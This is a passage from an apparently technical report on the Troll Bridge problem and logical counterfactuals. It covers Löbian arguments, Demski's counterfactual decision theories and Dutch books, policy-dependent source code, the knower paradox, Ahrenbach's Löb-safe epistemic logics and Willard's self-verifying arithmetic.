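Kosoy asked for a concrete problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for this reason. Demski didn't have one. He was arguing that nobody had an obvious way to pose an interesting version of Troll Bridge for such an agent, not that the agent would be defective. But he also thought that we learn less about rational agents from a theory that leaves out logical reasoning. A very capable learner presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, even if its learning rule doesn't refer to logic, and one can still ask how that reasoning leads it to cross the bridge. Demski found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners would eventually discard any internal model that failed at the bridge, and would then cross without giving anyone insight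 into the correct reasoning.

Kosoy also questioned the standard behind logical induction. She asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody can make those trades in the agent's environment. She would derive the rules for good belief from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the market approach, but replied that thinking about exploitation had led to many properties that are attractive for other reasons. If Kosoy is right, the free-money objection to Diffractor's cap is much weaker, because the agent could never have collected the money that the cap rules out.

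Logic constrains a BRIA much less than it constrains Diffractor's market. One of the BRIA's hypotheses may have found a proof that another's promise is false, and the agent will still follow the second hypothesis if it makes the higher bid. This applies to all its decisions, rather than being a special exception for the bridge, because the agent judges every hypothesis by its rewards. The drawback is that proofs save it less effort. The agent must still test a program that keeps promising a large reward for an option, even when there is a proof that the option yields nothing.

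The agent could still come to rely on logic through experience. Suppose one hypothesis, the *logician*, bases its recommendations on what it can prove in PA. It has kept its promises in thousands of other problems, so the agent now follows it except when testing something else. Demski claims that the troll bridge argument applies to any agent whose expectations respect the proofs it finds, as this agent's now do. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a test, and assume that PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Once the logician finds the proof, it recommends staying. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be running a test, so the bridge explodes. If PA can verify this reasoning, then by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to an explosion even without that assumption, and the agent stays off the bridge.

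The agent can recover if the troll responds only to whether PA is consistent, because a rival hypothesis that promises 1 for crossing will then pass every test and eventually outbid the logician. But if the troll punishes tests, the logician's forecast comes true every time, so the agent has no reason to drop it.

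## Counterfactuals that do not have to follow proofs

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also proposes a way for an agent to cross the troll's bridge while believing everything it has proved. Building on a view of Eisenstat's, it separates two expectations that evidential decision theory treats as one. The conditional expectation E[U | a] is the utility the agent expects on learning that it takes action a, and it has to follow every proof. The counterfactual expectation C(U | a) is the utility the agent expects would result if it took a. The agent chooses by C(U | a), which doesn't have to follow proofs.

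### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for choosing by counterfactuals. Demski was unpersuaded for a long time because the argument seemed to require an account of the *correct* counterfactuals, and nobody could say which logical facts "cause" which others. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think such an account was necessary. Probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities fit together, so that someone who gives rain 30% gives no rain 70%, and it leaves the choice of 30% to that person. Under the *subjective theory of counterfactuals*, a theory of choice should likewise set a few coherence conditions and leave the rest to the agent.

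Let C(A | B) be the claim that if B were true, A would be true. The main condition is:

C(A | B) and B together imply A.

An agent can test a counterfactual about an action only by taking that action. Suppose it believes that it would get $10 if it took the left-hand envelope. Taking the envelope and finding $5 would refute the belief, but nothing refutes it if the agent leaves the envelope alone.

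Demski's *permissive counterfactual decision theory* adds little to counterfactuals that do not have to follow proofs. The agent takes the action with the highest C(U | a), with no chicken rule and no random exploration. It experiments only when the information seems worth the risk, so it would not press a button that it thought would destroy the world. For example, suppose it is 90% sure that crossing a bridge always gives −10 and 10% sure that crossing always gives 10, while staying gives 0. A single crossing has an expected value of −8. But if there are 99 more rounds, a 10% chance of gaining 10 in each of them is worth 99, so the agent crosses once to find out.

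These counterfactuals also remain defined for actions that the agent knows it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent certain it will take the $5 can still expect 10 from taking the $10, although PA proves "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" for trivial reasons.

### The step that fails

The Löbian argument for the probabilistic agent started from a supposed proof of X, the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". From this it followed that the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason.

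That inference fails for an agent with C(U | cross) = 10 and C(U | stay) = 0. If PA proved X, the agent would be certain of X, and E[U | cross] would be −10, but C(U | cross) could still be 10. The agent would then cross for the expected gain and get 10, because this troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason. A proof of X would not make X true, so the premise required by Löb's theorem is missing.

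The same agent can face the original troll, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. If the two counterfactual values are fixed in the agent's program, a proof in PA can trace the program's execution and show that the agent crosses. X is then equivalent to the claim that the bridge blows up, which under the troll's rule is equivalent to □⊥. PA is sound, so it proves neither □⊥ nor X. Crossing is no evidence of inconsistency, because this agent crosses whether or not PA is consistent. If the agent gives probability p to PA being inconsistent, crossing has a conditional expectation of 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is close to 10 when p is small. The agent can therefore take the calculated risk of crossing, which the evidential agent could not.

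The drawback is how the agent would act if it did find a proof that crossing implies U = −10. Suppose it is also certain that it would get 10 if it crossed. By the coherence condition, crossing then implies U = 10. An agent that is certain of both implications has to conclude that it won't cross. It then crosses anyway, because 10 is more than 0. An agent with a chicken rule would also defy a prediction about itself, but this agent would do it for the payoff.

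### A bet against disagreement

Demski thinks the permissive theory allows too much, because an agent can lose money when its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He argues this with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent willingly accepts although together they guarantee a loss.

An early version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, targets causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by what it would cause. In the problem *Death in Damascus*, the agent can stay in the city or run, and Death has predicted its choice and waits wherever it will be. A causal agent treats Death's location as already settled and thinks it has a 1/2 chance of escaping whatever it does. As part of the same decision, it can pay 1 for a side bet that returns 3 if it survives. The bet seems worth 1.5, so the agent takes it. Immediately after acting, the agent considers what its action reveals about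 Death's prediction and sees no chance of surviving. It then sells the bet back for 0.5, losing 0.5 overall.

Diffractor doubted that this would work whenever the two expectations differ. For example, an agent might choose between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and go right only when a cosmic ray hits it, which costs another 1,000. The counterfactual expectation of going right is −10, but the conditional expectation is −1,010. If a bookmaker offered a bet large enough to make going right the better choice, going right would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray, and the gap that the bookmaker wanted to exploit would disappear. Demski answered that the bets can be too small to affect the decision, and that the bookmaker can sell the first one before the agent decides.

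His later version uses this order. To see how it works, take a version of Newcomb's problem in which a small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Call taking only the big box *one-boxing* and taking both boxes *two-boxing*. Suppose that the agent can't yet predict its own choice and gives each option probability 1/2. If its counterfactuals treat the contents of the boxes as settled, then

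- C(U | one-box) = 5 and C(U | two-box) = 6, but
- E[U | one-box] = 10 and E[U | two-box] = 1.

The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers for $2 a contract that pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. The agent knows that whenever it one-boxes it will find $10, so the contract has an expected value of ½ × (10 − 5) = $2.50. It buys.
2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. If the agent considers one-boxing, it expects U to be 5, so the contract looks worthless and selling it adds $1. If it considers two-boxing, the contract pays nothing, so selling it again adds $1.
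3. The agent therefore sells whichever option it takes. It has lost $1 for certain.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do. The agent sells the contract no matter which action it chooses, and it could have foreseen this when it bought the contract, so it doesn't help to reply that the agent has learned something by the time it sells.

How much the bookmaker can take depends on how likely the action is. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the contract is worth p × (10 − 10p) dollars to it before the decision, which is $2.50 when p is 1/2 but only about 10 cents when p is 0.01. If the agent is certain not to take the action, the contract is worth nothing and the argument gives no result. A defender of causal decision theory can therefore say that an agent that knows it will two-box is safe, since its two expectations agree about two-boxing and disagree only about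 one-boxing. Demski replies that realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes agents carry out their decisions. One reader considered an agent that sometimes acts by accident. If it decides to go left and a cosmic ray sends it right, it may have sold the contract in exactly the case where the contract would have paid. An agent that allows for such accidents has a reason to keep the contract. Demski responded that causal decision theory's advice can still be exploited, even if a careful agent can't be. The argument therefore seems persuasive when the agent is uncertain because it hasn't finished deciding, as in Newcomb's problem, but much less persuasive when the uncertainty comes from accidents. That limit is welcome, because in the cosmic-ray cases the conditional expectation is a poor guide to what the untaken action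 would bring.

The general idea also has support outside this discussion. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, then extends the example to a Dutch book over time. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, eventually accepted Demski's argument.

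### Equal in fact, different in a hypothesis

If an agent loses money when the two expectations disagree, it seems that it should use conditional expectations, and then it won't cross the bridge. Demski replies that a bookmaker can exploit only a disagreement that actually occurs. The two expectations have to be equal in situations that really arise, but the agent doesn't have to *calculate* one from the other, so they can still differ inside a hypothesis.

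If PA proves X, the conditional expectation of crossing the bridge falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation stays at 10. The agent therefore crosses and the bridge holds, so assuming that PA proves X does not lead to X. PA never proves X, partly because the agent would cross despite such a proof. Without a proof, nothing lowers the conditional expectation, and both expectations can be 10.

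In this example the two expectations agree only because someone chose the number 10. Demski wants a *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*, with enough extra conditions to make the agent's counterfactuals approach its conditional expectations as it learns. The conditions must not make the two always equal. In particular, they can't include the natural-looking rule that a proof of "if the agent does a, the outcome is o" determines what the agent expects if it were to do a. With that rule, a proof of X would again lead the agent to refuse to cross.

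### A lesson that permissive counterfactuals can miss

Repeating the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem shows why the theory needs extra conditions. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from a market like a logical inductor. One asset tracks what the agent would win this round by one-boxing, and another what it would win by two-boxing. Traders that assume the choice makes no difference to the big box hold most of the money. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, they price the assets at 10p and 1 + 10p. A rival trader assumes the big box's contents always match the choice, so it values the assets at 10 and 1.

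If the agent is almost certain to two-box, everyone expects two-boxing to pay about $1, and the result teaches the market nothing. The round should be more informative when p is 1/2, which can happen if the value of experimenting makes the two options look about equally good. The majority then price the assets at 5 and 6. The rival buys one share of the one-boxing asset and sells one share of the two-boxing asset, with these results:

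| Agent's choice | Asset | Price before | Price after | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Bought: winnings from one-boxing | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| One-box | Sold: winnings from two-boxing | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| Two-box | Bought: winnings from one-boxing | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Two-box | Sold: winnings from two-boxing | 6 | 1 | +5 |

The agent's winnings determine the price of the asset for the action it took. No observation determines the other asset's price, so the majority set it. After the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the majority conclude that it would have won $11 by two-boxing. The rival correctly predicts the agent's winnings every time but only breaks even. The same happens for any other value of p. The rival's wealth never grows relative to the majority's, and the agent can keep two-boxing and winning $1 when it could have won $10 by one-boxing.

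Demski says this is probably the result and leaves open whether a cleverer trader could profit. A reader thought that the price of the untested asset might not move, in which case the rival would win. Demski expected the price to follow the majority but said it would be great if the reader was right.

Eisenstat at one point defended the majority's view by suggesting that the predictor might fill the big box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and leave it empty if the agent one-boxes for the money. No experiment could rule this out, because the agent would be one-boxing as an experiment in every test. If the suspicion were correct, an agent that could hold it would do better than one whose theory excluded it. But an agent that uses such suspicions to defend any belief about untaken actions can't learn much from experiments. Demski also expects such an agent to do badly at tiling,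 because if it might face Newcomb's problem later, it has a reason to turn itself into a one-boxer beforehand.

### Refundable bets

One repair Demski suggests is to cancel every bet about the action the agent doesn't take. This removes the second and third rows of the table. The rival then gains $5 whichever option the agent takes, the majority lose $5, and after enough uncertain rounds the market comes to favour one-boxing.

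Ordinary conditional bets already work this way, but their prices change in response to proofs. Suppose a conditional bet that the bridge holds if the agent crosses costs 90 cents. A buyer can build this bet from one share that pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, plus 0.9 of a share that pays $1 if the agent stays. Once PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the first share is worthless. Traders sell it until its price reaches 0, and the conditional probability of a safe crossing also falls to 0.

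Demski instead proposes making the conditional bet a single contract that nobody can split into parts. If the agent crosses, the contract pays $1 if the bridge holds and nothing if it blows up. If the agent stays, the buyer gets the 90 cents back. A trader that has seen the proof can still sell this contract, but the proof doesn't guarantee a profit. The trader breaks even if the agent stays, loses 10 cents if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, and makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. Traders would learn that following proofs is profitable in most matters, but the market could keep an exception for a bridge that never blows up.

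This is a large departure from probability theory. The usual *ratio formula* defines P(A | B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Philosophers who reject it as a definition usually do so because it fails when P(B) is 0, and they keep it for every other case. Demski's contracts could violate it even when P(B) is well above 0. He thinks someone may once have worked out similar contracts for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct them. That version probably did react to proofs.

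Refunds also mean that the agent probably needs the chicken rule again, to keep every action's probability above 0. If the agent never takes some action, traders get their money back on every bet about it, and experience never corrects the price. The rule need not revive the Löbian argument. Even under the hypothesis that PA proves X, the agent may have crossed because the contracts favoured crossing rather than because of the chicken rule, and in that case the bridge holds.

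However, the contracts alone don't guarantee that the agent crosses. Demski conceded in a discussion that the agent could become vulnerable again if wealth is initially distributed among the traders in the wrong way. Diffractor's capped market has the same weakness.

### A troll that punishes the gap

The troll could adapt again by blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses while C(U | cross) differs from E[U | cross]. Assume again that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation is −10, and it would cross only if its counterfactual expectation were higher, so the two differ and the bridge blows up. PA can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The conditional expectation is now actually −10, which differs from the counterfactual expectation of an agent that still expects to gain by crossing. Such an agent crosses, gets −10, and then has to revise its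 expectation.

Demski considers this troll unfair. An agent following evidential decision theory would stay, and the troll punishes anyone who chooses differently, so nobody can cross safely. His test requires a genuine Troll Bridge problem to leave the agent an apparent way out.

The objection holds for agents that respect logic, but Diffractor's agent avoids it. That agent chooses by a conditional price and has no separate counterfactual expectation, so there is no gap between the two for this troll to punish, and the agent can keep crossing. The troll looks impossible only if one assumes that an agent must believe everything it has proved. The dispute is partly about that requirement, so the charge of unfairness can't settle it.

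### Whether the looseness has only moved

Diffractor's market loosens beliefs, whereas Demski's agent would believe the proof completely but choose as if it had not found it, so the looseness moves from belief to choice. Demski partly accepts this description, saying that one could think of his proposals as more principled reasons for a loose relationship with logic.

The move still makes a difference, because Demski's agent prices every theorem at $1 and so avoids the free-money objection to Diffractor's market. Its departure from logic at the bridge is also only hypothetical, because it never finds the proof it would ignore.

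One reader asked whether anyone could rely on such an agent elsewhere, since it might also use a counterfactual it has proved false when the proof is a useful warning. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice" he was making, and argued that any solution needs something similar. He added that the counterfactual would be wrong in logic but not in reality. The agent needs its counterfactuals to come true when it acts on them, and an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good evidence about the next one.

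This answer works for bridges that the agent can cross repeatedly, but not for a proof about something it has never tried. Suppose an agent proves that mixing two chemicals in its store will cause an explosion. Under the permissive theory, it can still expect a good result until it mixes them. Under the restrictive theory, it could have learned from other cases that counterfactuals usually follow proofs, but it would need to know that the chemicals belong with those cases and the bridge doesn't. Before the first crossing, nothing in its experience distinguishes the chemicals from the bridge. Distinguishing useful proofs from harmful ones was also a problem for Diffractor's cap.

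The agent might also learn the harmful rule for itself. A reader pointed out that a system with no built-in logic might come to reason in a way close to PA, and the troll could then respond to an inconsistency in that reasoning. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. The learner in the previous section that came to trust its logician had the same problem.

### Permission to cross

The permissive theory allows a rational agent to cross but does not require it to. An agent with C(U | cross) = −10 and C(U | stay) = 0 never crosses, so it never tests its expectation about crossing, and the coherence condition does not rule that expectation out. The agent may even have formed it by following the Löbian proof. Demski accepted this in reply to a critic and said he was broadening the definition of a rational agent to permit crossing. He added that if he thought the proof was actively irrational,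 he ought to be able to rule it out.

The critic wanted more, because if nobody can say which inference in the argument is mistaken, it is hard to see why a good method of learning counterfactuals would avoid it. Demski suggests that the mistake is the step from "PA refutes 'the agent crosses and gets 10'" to "the agent should not expect 10 if it were to cross". The five-and-ten agent made the same mistake about the $10. So far, though, this diagnosis only gives a reason not to require the step, and an agent can still choose to take it.

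A theory of learning might turn the permission into a recommendation. If the agent thinks that crossing could be good and that no mistake would be catastrophic, the value of information can be enough to make it try the bridge, as in the example with 99 further rounds. Demski hopes to prove that such agents explore sufficiently unless they believe in traps. This result would show that refusing to cross from a lack of curiosity is a mistake, but it would not help an agent that is already certain of disaster or one facing a troll that punishes experiments.

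### Changing the source code instead

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* tries to avoid any conflict between counterfactuals and proofs. Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is a program A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. To say that it could have taken action Y instead, the robot seems to need a logically impossible world in which A outputs Y.

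Under *policy-dependent source code*, if the robot had taken Y, its program would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would not have found A when it looked. The imagined world therefore contains no contradiction. This removes the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule. A proof that A takes the $5 does not establish anything about what the agent would get by taking the $10, because an agent that took the $10 would not be running A.

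This approach gives up the ordinary order of time, because what the robot finds when it reads its code depends on what it does afterwards. It also does not specify which other program to imagine. Taylor says that whether the agent fails at the troll's bridge depends on this choice, since many ways of altering the program are "stupid". For example, a program identical to A except for an added instruction to cross this bridge might be what the troll punishes.

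A commenter objected that the most plausible world containing a different program might be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs might exist mainly in strange worlds, a few of which might offer huge rewards. If about one in ten of these worlds does, the commenter suggested, the agent might go right in about a tenth of all rounds to imitate the programs that get those rewards, and never learn to always go left.

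Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program built to maximise its payoff does so by taking the smaller payoff than to imagine that an agent that goes right is maximising something else. Taylor also expected the approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat the kind of agent one is as something that depends on one's choice. This resemblance is worrying at the bridge, where evidential reasoning goes wrong. Policy-dependent source code keeps every theorem about the actual program, but one must then decide which program to imagine instead of which counterfactuals to believe, and Taylor doesn't claim to have a worked-out answer.

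### An unfinished construction

Demski wrote in 2021 that he had regarded the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from the mathematics. In the same essay, he acknowledged that he had not concretely constructed any way out, and he listed the missing work. One option was to find conditions that let the rival trader win in the repeated Newcomb's problem without making counterfactuals follow proofs at the bridge. The other was to define the refundable contracts and show that a market can price them. Either version would also need theorems about learning and tiling. Even a complete version would not handle counterfactual mugging, which requires an updateless agent.

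It isn't even clear what kind of thing a counterfactual should be. The coherence condition treats C(A | B) as a sentence that is true or false, but an agent that compares expected utilities needs something more like a conditional probability. Demski had hoped that the probability of the sentence would equal the counterfactual probability. A similar hope for ordinary conditionals, known as Stalnaker's thesis, runs into a short calculation. Suppose that the probability of "if A, then B" is always P(B | A), whatever else the agent learns. Then

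P(if A, then B) = P(B | A and B) · P(B) + P(B | A and not B) · P(not B) = 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(not B) = P(B).

So P(B | A) would always equal P(B), which means learning A could never change the probability of B. Demski granted that his own hope might fail for a similar reason.

As far as the public discussion shows, nobody has constructed the theory since. Readers of the essay have asked whether anyone has seriously attempted the mathematics. One commenter outlined a candidate that would cross the bridge, cooperate with its own copy and usually keep its counterfactuals in line with its conditional expectations. The commenter had not fully formalised it and had no theory of learning or tiling. The commenter first said that it would one-box in Newcomb's problem, then that this depended on the problem's setup.

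## Logics that keep closure and limit self-knowledge

Demski's agent escapes the Löbian proof because its counterfactuals can differ from what it has proved. Logicians who study knowledge and belief have mostly instead described agents that believe every consequence of their beliefs but are limited in what they can assume about their own knowledge. Some limit is unavoidable, because two natural assumptions about knowledge contradict each other.

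### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the *paradox of the knower* in 1960. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher announces an exam on a day the students will not know in advance. The purified version needs only a sentence δ equivalent to "δ is not known". If a theory of arithmetic has a predicate K for "is known", the fixed-point lemma supplies such a sentence.

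Assume two principles about K:

- *Truth.* K(φ) → φ. Whatever is known is true.
- *Necessitation.* If the theory proves φ, it also proves K(φ). Theorems are known.

The theory then proves each of these lines:

1. δ ↔ ¬K(δ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. K(δ) → δ, by Truth.
3. K(δ) → ¬K(δ), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(δ), from line 3.
5. δ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(δ), from line 5 by Necessitation.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Montague later generalized this argument into a theorem about necessity and similar notions. As presented in *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt 2008), the theorem requires only the two principles and Robinson's arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA and has no induction. The derivation never assumes that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows, or that it knows what it knows. An agent that has proved very little can still run into the problem, because the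 proof takes six lines.

Provability in PA avoids the paradox because it satisfies Necessitation but not Truth. If K(φ) means □φ, then δ is Gödel's sentence, and PA can't prove line 2.

For knowledge, it is harder to say which principle to give up. Nobody can know something false, so Truth looks like part of what "know" means. A natural defence of Necessitation assumes that a justified true belief always counts as knowledge, which many philosophers deny. On that assumption, someone who has proved δ knows it, because they believe it, have an excellent justification, and are right.

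Many logicians concluded instead that "is known" should not be a predicate of sentences. In *modal logic*, K is an operator that, like "not", attaches directly to a sentence rather than to its code number. The language then has no obvious way to construct δ. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that modal logics are no safer than predicate theories once they too allow self-reference. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, also argues that switching to operators is not enough. If a modal logic has a sentence d and the axiom d ↔ ¬Kd, all six lines can be derived as before.

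An agent that reasons about its own program needs some self-reference, so its designer can't ban it entirely. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives examples of beliefs an intelligent agent should be able to have about itself, such as that it doesn't know enough about a problem to solve it. Bolander constructs consistent theories for such agents by graphing which sentences depend on which others for their truth, and using properties of these graphs to identify when self-reference is harmless.

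### Smullyan's reasoners

*Logicians who reason about themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) studies belief, which might seem safer for an agent than knowledge because it does not have to be true. The paper replaces formal theories with imaginary people. In a passage that Ahrenbach quotes, Smullyan notes "a complete parallelism between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove propositions".

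Write Bφ for "the reasoner believes φ", and suppose that the reasoner has these properties:

- *Closure.* It believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
- *Positive introspection.* If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- *Belief in its own consistency.* It believes ¬B⊥.

It also believes that it has the first two properties.

Smullyan liked to set such problems on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight". The reasoner accepts the rules of the island, and comes to believe each of these lines:

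1. k ↔ ¬Bk, by the rules of the island.
2. Bk → B¬Bk, from line 1 by closure.
3. Bk → BBk, by positive introspection.
4. Bk → B⊥, from lines 2 and 3 by closure.
5. ¬B⊥, by its belief in its own consistency.
6. ¬Bk, from lines 4 and 5.
7. k, from lines 1 and 6.

So the reasoner believes that the native is a knight. By positive introspection, it believes that it believes this, which contradicts line 6. It therefore believes a contradiction, and by closure it believes everything.

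A reasoner that didn't assume its own consistency would stop at line 4. It could still conclude that *if* it is consistent, it will never believe the native is a knight. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated in terms of belief.

Smullyan called a reasoner *modest* if it believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" only when it already believes φ. By Löb's theorem, every consistent reasoner is modest if it has closure, positive introspection, and access to the necessary self-referential sentences. Modesty keeps a reasoner's beliefs consistent but doesn't help at the troll's bridge. The agents that refuse to cross are modest, and their refusal follows from Löb's theorem.

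### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

Löb's theorem for belief depends on closure, positive introspection, Necessitation and a self-referential sentence. Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection and keeps the other three. He argues that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so any logic meant for humanlike agents has to allow them.

On this basis, he rejects four standard logics:

- *S5*, the most widely used logic of knowledge, has Truth and *negative introspection*: an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't know it. These two principles imply positive introspection.
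- *S4*, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, has Truth and positive introspection.
- Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's logic combines S5 knowledge with consistent beliefs that the agent knows it has.
- *KD45*, the standard logic of belief, has belief consistency and both kinds of introspection.

In S4 and S5, the Truth axiom Kφ → φ holds for every φ. The agent knows each instance of it, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every φ. In KD45, ¬B⊥ is a theorem, so the agent believes that it is consistent and, like Smullyan's reasoner, becomes inconsistent.

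Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, which he calls "Löb-safe". Below, ⟨B⟩φ abbreviates ¬B¬φ and ⟨K⟩φ abbreviates ¬K¬φ. Both systems contain the following axioms and rules:

- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and the same for B.
- Truth: Kφ → φ.
- Belief Consistency: Bφ → ⟨B⟩φ.
- Knowledge entails Belief: Kφ → Bφ.
- Modus ponens: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.
- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ.

Each system adds one more axiom. LSEDᴿ adds *Reasonable Belief*, Bφ → ⟨B⟩Kφ, which means that an agent that believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. LSEDˢ adds the weaker *Supported Belief*, Bφ → ⟨K⟩Kφ, which means that an agent that believes φ doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, Bφ → BKφ, because an agent that took all its beliefs for knowledge would regain positive introspection. He then gives small models in which positive introspection and Löb's theorem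 both fail for belief.

### Whether the Löb-safe logics survive

Both systems become inconsistent if all self-referential sentences are allowed. Ahrenbach doesn't test them against the knower paradox, so this check is the report's own. Both contain Truth and Necessitation for K, and the six-line derivation needs only these and δ. Removing positive introspection makes no difference, because the derivation doesn't use it.

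Ahrenbach can't easily exclude δ. He describes self-referential sentences by the pattern φ ↔ (Bφ → ψ) and adds that K could replace B. If ψ is a contradiction, the version with K is φ ↔ ¬Kφ, which is the knower sentence.

LSEDᴿ has a second problem, even if only beliefs can refer to themselves. Let g be a sentence for which g ↔ ¬Bg is a theorem:

1. Bg → B¬Bg, because g implies ¬Bg.
2. B¬Bg → B¬Kg, because knowledge entails belief, so whatever the agent doesn't believe it doesn't know.
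3. Bg → ¬B¬Kg, by Reasonable Belief.
4. ¬Bg, from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. g, from line 4.
6. Bg, from line 5 by Necessitation, since knowledge entails belief.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, although the derivation never uses Truth. This derivation doesn't carry over to LSEDˢ, where line 3 would require the agent to know that it doesn't know g. The original knower derivation still produces a contradiction in LSEDˢ.

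Ahrenbach's models contain no such sentences, so they don't rule out these contradictions. Truth holds in the models because the agent's knowledge at each world leaves that world open as a possibility. If some sentence d were equivalent to ¬Kd at every world, then d would be true at every world, so the agent would know it everywhere, which is impossible. Ahrenbach points to common knowledge as a kind of self-reference that these logics already permit. If φ is common knowledge, then φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. But this definition involves no negation, so it doesn't produce the conflict that δ does. A designer could allow sentences of this kind and ban δ, but that would give up the freedom Ahrenbach wanted.

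The system is consistent if the agent has only beliefs and we keep only closure, Belief Consistency and Necessitation. To see this, imagine a series of stages. At stage 0, the agent's beliefs are arbitrary. At each later stage, it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. From stage 1 onward its beliefs are closed and consistent, because the truths of any single stage are. Any proof uses Necessitation only a finite number of times, so its conclusion is true at every sufficiently late stage. No contradiction is true at any stage, so the system doesn't prove one.

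The sentence g alternates between true and false from one stage to the next. When g is true, the agent doesn't believe it. One stage later, the agent believes g and also believes that it doesn't believe g. The belief axioms avoid contradiction only because the agent can be wrong in this way about its own beliefs.

This agent would still find the Löbian proof at the bridge if it knows its own program and acts on what it proves. The argument for this is again this report's own. The agent's theorems follow from axioms and rules that a program can list, and its theory includes PA, so it can express "my theory proves φ" as an arithmetical sentence □φ. The derivability conditions hold for □ whether or not the agent has positive introspection for B. The proof of X ("if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up") therefore works with □ as before. Once the agent finds the proof, it believes X by Necessitation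 and stays off the bridge.

B and □ can differ because the theory proves ¬B⊥ but, if it is consistent, can't prove ¬□⊥. So the agent can't prove that it believes exactly what its theory proves. It could avoid the Löbian proof only by not knowing its own source code, but it would then also lose the cooperation of the FairBots, which need Löb's theorem to cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether Löb-safe agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

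### Willard's self-verifying theories

One can also weaken the arithmetic. In 1993, the computer scientist Dan Willard published the first of his consistent theories that prove their own consistency. These theories lack some of the arithmetic that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires, so they don't contradict it. His later papers include *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011).

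In particular, they don't prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product. In the best-known versions, addition is total, and multiplication is a relation defined using division. Such a theory can check any specific multiplication, such as 6 times 7 is 42, but it can't prove the general statement. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) lists several of Willard's papers on such systems.

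Consistency depends on multiplication because multiplication affects how quickly a theory can show that large numbers exist, and long proofs have large code numbers. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. A theory without total multiplication can't show that numbers exist at the rate squaring produces them, so it can't use some ordinary arguments about very long proofs.

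Willard's method adds an axiom that refers to itself, roughly "no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this sentence". Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, but Willard proves from outside the weaker theories that they remain consistent with it. The extended theory can also include any true sentence stating that every number passes some mechanical check, so it could contain many of PA's useful theorems, such as the statement that no counterexample to some theorem exists. It lacks certain guarantees that a number, or the output of a program, will exist.

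The theory's definition of a proof matters too. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) studies these theories using *analytic tableaux*. A tableau proves a sentence by assuming it is false, breaking the assumption into simpler cases, and showing that each case ends in a contradiction. Unlike ordinary proofs, tableaux have no rule for combining proofs of φ → ψ and φ into a proof of ψ. A tableau for ψ still exists, but it may be enormously longer than the tableaux for φ → ψ and φ, and a theory this weak can't prove that such long tableaux always exist. This removes the usual justification for D2, the condition that provability is closed under modus ponens.

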